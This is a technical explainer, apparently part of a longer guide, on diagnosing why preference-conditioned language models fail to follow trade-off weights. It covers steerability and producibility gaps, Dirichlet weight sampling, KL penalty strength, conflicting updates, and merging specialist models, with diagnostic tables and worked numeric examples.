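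| Symptom | Possible cause | Confirming test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores barely change over the sweep | The model doesn't use the weights | Compare the probabilities of fixed answers at each weight | A clearer request format |
| The model gives only extreme answers, or only one compromise | Training sampled the wrong weights | Train briefly at the missing weights | A different sampling distribution |
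| The order is right but the total range is small | The KL penalty is too strong | Retrain with a smaller β | A smaller β |
| Behavior is erratic between neighboring weights | Updates for different weights conflict | Train a separate copy at one failed weight | Meta-learning |
| Separately trained models all leave the same gap | The weighted sum never selects those answers | Train with another objective | Tchebycheff scalarization |
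| Merged specialists do badly at middle weights | The merging rule | Mix the specialists' predictions instead | Specialists trained on mixed rewards |

Uneven steps and side effects also have repairs of their own, namely remapping the control and reinforcement learning on steering error.

### Whether the model can produce the answer

A user may get a poor answer because the model can't write a better one, or because the request fails to bring out a better one that the model can write. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two by writing the user's total loss of reward as a sum:

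(best possible reward − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − what the user gets).

The first part is the *producibility gap* and the second is the *steerability gap*.

For a model that takes preference weights, the reward is the weighted total at the requested setting. Suppose all the weight is on objective 1, where the best score any model reaches is 4. One of the invented models from earlier always scores 3, so its shortfall of 1 is a producibility gap. The model with its ends swapped scores 1 at this setting but 4 at the opposite one, so its shortfall of 3 is entirely a steerability gap. Switching the second model's labels would close its gap, so better training data is unnecessary.

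A sweep may not bring out everything a model can produce, so the evaluator should also try plain written instructions and sample many answers per prompt. Finding the wanted answer shows that the model can produce it, but failing to find it is inconclusive because a better prompt might still work.

Vafa and colleagues measured the steerability gap by itself by asking people to reproduce an output using the same model that had generated it, so the target was always producible. In the main study, 277 people tried to reproduce 554 images from ten image generators, with five attempts per image. Raters said they would be dissatisfied with 60% of the results. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Much of the improvement seems to have been luck. When GPT-4o rewrote people's first prompts without seeing the target, the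 best of its results achieved 52% of the human improvement with the same number of attempts and 87% with 20.

A smaller study tested five language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model rewrote news headlines in a particular style, and 62 people tried to get it to produce the same rewrites. Raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results, and the last attempt beat the first 47% of the time, no better than chance.

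These results may make the language models look less steerable than they are. Participants could not use words from the target headline unless the original headline also contained them, a restriction ordinary users don't face. Language models also normally sample their text, so even the prompt that created the target might not produce it again. Rerunning that prompt and rating the new output would show how much of the gap comes from chance.

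Vafa and colleagues also tested a repair that leaves the generator unchanged. Users of Stable Diffusion 1.4 chose between suggested variations of an image instead of rewriting their prompts, and reinforcement learning set how far the suggestions varied. The last image was closer to the target than the first 74% of the time, compared with 55% when users rewrote their prompts. A similar control for text could show answers from several nearby trade-off weights and let the user pick one.

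Making a model worse can also shrink the steerability gap. Restricting an image generator to a few random seeds let people steer it more accurately, but it could no longer match images from other models as closely. A language model with only two stock answers would be easy to steer for the same reason.

### Whether the model uses the weights

An evaluator with access to a model's probabilities can test this without generating new text. Take two fixed answers to one prompt, such as the hat and pole answers to the crocodile question, and compute how much more likely the model makes one than the other at each humor weight w. From the earlier formula for the best model under a KL penalty,

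log[π(hat) / π(pole)] = log[π₀(hat) / π₀(pole)] + [w × humor gap + (1 − w) × helpfulness gap] / β,

where each gap is the hat answer's reward minus the pole answer's. The right-hand side is a straight line in w. If the hat answer scores 1 point higher on humor and 1 point lower on helpfulness, and β = 0.2, the log-odds should rise by 1 for every 0.1 of humor weight.

Real models will not follow the line exactly, but how they depart from it can help identify the cause of a failure. A flat line means the weight has no effect on this choice. A staircase suggests that the model treats each requested weight as the nearest one it was trained on. If the line rises steadily while the measured scores stay flat, the model is using the requested weights, and the dead zone comes from β or from the starting model's preferences. The evaluator should average over many pairs of plausible answers. If the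 starting model also sees the weights, as in MAESTRO, the evaluator also needs to subtract that model's log-odds at each setting.

The request's wording is the easiest thing to change. MAESTRO covered less of the front at the extremes without its descriptions of the objectives. Lee and colleagues found that the descriptions helped most with humor and helpfulness. This makes sense, because "humor" alone doesn't suggest the brief, casual replies that their scorer rewards. But the descriptions aren't enough on their own, because the untrained model received the same text and its answers barely changed.

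A long user prompt may also weaken the effect of the weights. Lee and colleagues suggest this is one reason MAESTRO's lead was largest on BeaverTails, where prompts are longer than in HH-RLHF. An evaluator can compare how closely the model follows the weights on short and long prompts, and can also swap the order in which the request lists the objectives. If swapping changes the answers, the model is partly responding to position.

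*UC-MOA* (2025) argues that some methods rely on language models' limited ability to reason about numbers. It proposes the larger change of conditioning the model on utility functions, each representing a different pattern of preferences, instead of on raw numerical values. This could help a model that confuses 0.3 with 0.4, but the user's request then has to match one of the available functions.

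### Which weights the model trained on

Methods that train a single model usually draw a new weight vector for each example from a Dirichlet distribution. With two objectives and the same parameter α for both, the probability density at weight w is proportional to [w(1 − w)]^(α − 1). Weights near 0 and 1 are the most likely when α is below 1, and weights near 0.5 are the most likely when α is above 1.

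| α | Weights within 0.1 of either end | Weights between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 47% |

Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B with each of these distributions and found that the best choice depended on the objectives. α = 5 gave the best front for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humor and helpfulness, where the front collapsed. Sampling near the ends with α = 0.5 restored that front, although none of the three distributions covered the hardest settings.

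Gupta and colleagues had found something similar with MO-ODPO on PaLM 2. For helpfulness and harmlessness, a low α produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On summaries, a high α produced responses bunched around a single point on the front. The best values were 1.0 for helpfulness and harmlessness and 0.7 for summaries. Lee and colleagues also cite Conditional Language Policy, which found that a model given its weights in the prompt was particularly sensitive to this choice and became more steerable as the distribution narrowed. These findings don't support any single default.

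MO-ODPO's training method suggests one possible cause of the single-point collapse. Suppose answer A beats answer B by 0.4 on helpfulness and loses by 0.1 on harmlessness. A then has the higher weighted total whenever the helpfulness weight is above 0.2. If the weights are sampled with α = 5, A has the higher total in 98% of training draws, so the model can learn to prefer A and ignore the weights. With α = 0.5, that falls to 70%. If A is better on both objectives, changing the sampling distribution doesn't help, because A has the higher total under any weights. The starting model must therefore already produce answers with different strengths for this kind of training to teach it to choose between them.

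To check whether sampling caused the failure, an evaluator can briefly train the finished model at the weights where it failed. If its scores at those weights improve quickly, the original training probably sampled them too rarely.

MAESTRO avoids a fixed choice by letting an *adversary* change the distribution during training. It starts with α = 1 for every objective and repeats four steps:

1. Draw eight weight vectors from the current distribution and generate an answer for each.
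2. Compare each answer's rewards with those of the rest of the batch, as described earlier, and add up the results using its weights. Call this total R.
3. Multiply each objective's α by exp(−0.1 × g). Here g is the batch average of (R − mean R) × (log w − expected log w), where w is that objective's weight and the expectation is under the current distribution.
4. Draw weights for 64 training prompts from the new distribution and update the model by reinforcement learning.

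For example, suppose a batch has only two answers, one with a humor weight of 0.9 and R = 0.3, and the other with a humor weight of 0.5 and R = 0.5. The α for humor rises from 1 to 1.003, and the α for the other objective falls to 0.992. The average humor weight in training therefore moves from 0.5 to 0.503, slightly closer to 0.9, the setting that did worse.

The argument for using an adversary is that an average can hide poor performance on a small group of weights. If 10% of training weights are in a difficult region, a change that lowers performance by 0.1 there and raises it by 0.1 everywhere else still raises the average by 0.08.

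But a low return doesn't necessarily mean that a weight needs more training. On a straight front from (0, 1) to (1, 0), a perfect model has a weighted total of 1 at either end and 0.5 in the middle, so the adversary would move toward the middle even though nothing is wrong there. The shortfall from the best achievable total would be a better guide, but measuring it requires separate models. Lee and colleagues report that returns were far higher at the ends than near the center and that the adversary concentrated on the interior. Its success on humor and helpfulness is therefore somewhat puzzling, because sampling near the center failed on that pair. The adversary may have moved only slightly inward, or changing the distribution during training may matter more than the final distribution. A plot of α over time would help settle this.

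MAESTRO takes little compute to train. On BeaverTails, it took 8.95 hours on an A100 processor, roughly as long as training one policy for a single weight. Training eleven separate policies took 101.94 hours, or about 9.3 hours each. Rewards-in-Context and Panacea each took about 20 hours. Testing three fixed values of α would presumably take three MAESTRO runs, or about 27 hours.

If the range is still too small, the KL penalty may be the cause. Lee and colleagues point out that a shared model that ignores the reward weights it is given is effectively trained on each reward at its average weight, which is 1/M for M objectives. β therefore has to be divided by M to keep each reward as strong relative to the penalty as it is in a specialist. The fronts improved when they lowered β from 0.2 to 0.1 with two objectives and to 0.067 with three. However, they also let the model move further from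 its starting point before an automatic control tightened the penalty, which may account for some of the improvement.

### Conflicting updates and missing regions

A single model can also fail because training at one weight undoes what it learned at another. Suppose a parameter should rise by 1 to improve answers at a humor weight of 0.9 and fall by 1 to improve them at 0.1. The average update is zero, so the parameter doesn't change, although two separate models, one for each weight, could both improve.

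*Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, calls this kind of failure an *Optimization Gap*, in which conflicting gradients fragment the model's behavior across preferences. It distinguishes this from a *Geometric Gap*, in which a weighted sum can't reach the parts of the Pareto front that curve inward. According to its abstract, both gaps appear when models trade helpfulness against harmlessness, and closing only one is not enough in that setting. The paper evaluates a repair that combines meta-learning with a scalarization suited to the front's shape.

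*One Model, Many Goals* describes a similar pair of repairs, called MERIDIAN. Training optimizes the model for each preference separately, then combines the results by moving the shared parameters part of the way toward the adapted ones, as in Reptile, an earlier meta-learning algorithm. With only one training step per preference, this would be the same as averaging the updates, and the conflict would remain. Taking several steps gives a different result, but it isn't obvious that the model will be steerable, because Reptile prepares a model to learn new tasks with a little more training, and moving a slider involves no training.

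MERIDIAN's second part is smoothed Tchebycheff scalarization, which replaces the largest weighted shortfall with a smooth approximation. The abstract claims denser coverage of the front, better access to its extremes and better results on unseen preferences. Neither abstract gives effect sizes. The two repairs are so similar that the papers shouldn't count as independent support for each other.

An evaluator can tell the two gaps apart by training a separate copy of the model at one failed weight. If the copy reaches the missing scores with the same weighted sum, that objective can select them, so the shared training caused the gap. If copies trained at several closely spaced weights all skip the same region, the objective may be the cause. But a sharp corner in the front would also leave a gap, so the evaluator can then train with Tchebycheff scalarization and see where the new point falls.

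The new point should also beat a random mixture of its neighbors. If it doesn't, it won't extend the front of average scores, though it could still be useful to someone who wants a compromise in every answer.

Testing whether both repairs are necessary takes four training runs: one with neither repair, one with each repair alone, and one with both. All four need the same amount of training. Otherwise the run with both repairs might do better only because it trained longer.

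### Merged models that miss the middle

Rewarded Soups never trains at intermediate weights, so its training never tests whether the merged model gives good compromises. In an example of what can go wrong, three possible answers score (1, 0), (0.8, 0.8) and (0, 1), the starting model makes them equally likely, and β = 0.1.

| Model | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist on objective 1 | 88% | 12% | Below 0.01% |
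| Specialist on objective 2 | Below 0.01% | 12% | 88% |
| Average of their probabilities | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Average of their log-probabilities, rescaled | 5% | 91% | 5% |
| Best model at equal weights | 5% | 91% | 5% |

Neither specialist gives the compromise often, but both assign it a fairly high probability, so averaging their log-probabilities favors it. MOD approximates this averaging over whole answers by working one token at a time. Merging parameters matches neither kind of average exactly, and its result depends on the network. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that the assumption behind parameter merging can fail for models trained with the usual KL penalty. This rules out a general guarantee but does not show that any particular merge is bad.

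This suggests running MOD with the same specialists at the failed weight, a test that needs no training. If MOD gives good compromises and the merged model doesn't, the specialists already contain what is needed and the parameter merge is losing it.

Bone Soups instead changes the specialists, training them on skewed mixtures of rewards, such as (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), so that each learns to balance the rewards to some degree. It then has to convert the user's weights into merging coefficients that account for the skew. The natural conversion picks coefficients that make the weighted average of the specialists' training weights equal the user's weights. If the user requests a weight of 0.6 for the first reward, the coefficients are 0.75 and 0.25, because 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6.

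Requests below 0.3 or above 0.7 are harder. A request for 1 needs coefficients of 1.75 and −0.75, which pushes the parameters past the first specialist. With a skew of 0.6 instead of 0.7, the coefficients would be 3 and −2. This could explain why Lee and colleagues saw the front collapse at some skews, especially 0.6, which they say the original paper recommends. Specialists trained at 0.6 and 0.4 are also more alike, so the merge would amplify any random differences between them.

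With a skew of 0.7, Bone Soups did better than Rewarded Soups. For humor and helpfulness on BeaverTails, it raised the lowest weighted total over the sweep from 0.35 to 0.67 and the highest from 2.35 to 2.49. The lowest total rose more, as one would expect if the problem was at the middle weights. Joint training removes the need to merge, and Lin and colleagues used it for PARM's helper.

### What to measure after a repair

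A repair can improve a model's results on one measurement and worsen them on another, so the evaluator should repeat the whole set of tests on new prompts.

| Repair | Should improve | Could get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Let users choose among several answers | How close users get to what they want | Time and cost per request |
| Describe the objectives more fully | Range at the extremes | Side effects, if the description adds something like brevity |
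| Condition on utility functions | Order, if the model was misreading numbers | Control between the available functions |
| Sample more weights near the ends | Total range | Scores and spacing in the middle |
| Sample more weights near the middle | Quality of compromises | Total range |
| Use an adversary | Largest shortfall and lowest weighted total | The total at the best-served weight |
| Lower β | Total range | Evenness, held-out scores and fluency |
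| Use meta-learning | Order and quality at unseen weights | Training cost |
| Use Tchebycheff scalarization | Coverage of gaps in the front | The mean inner product, which training no longer maximizes |
| Merge specialists trained on mixed rewards | Weighted totals in the middle | The ends, where a coefficient can be negative |

The simplest control is to train the original model for longer, because its range may be narrow only because training stopped too early. Gupta and colleagues found that MO-ODPO's front on summaries was narrow after one epoch (one pass through the training data) and considerably wider after more. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented the method on LLaMA-2-7B, extra epochs raised the scores slightly but did not widen the front. In the first case, without this control, a gain that extra epochs alone would have produced could have been attributed to a new training method.
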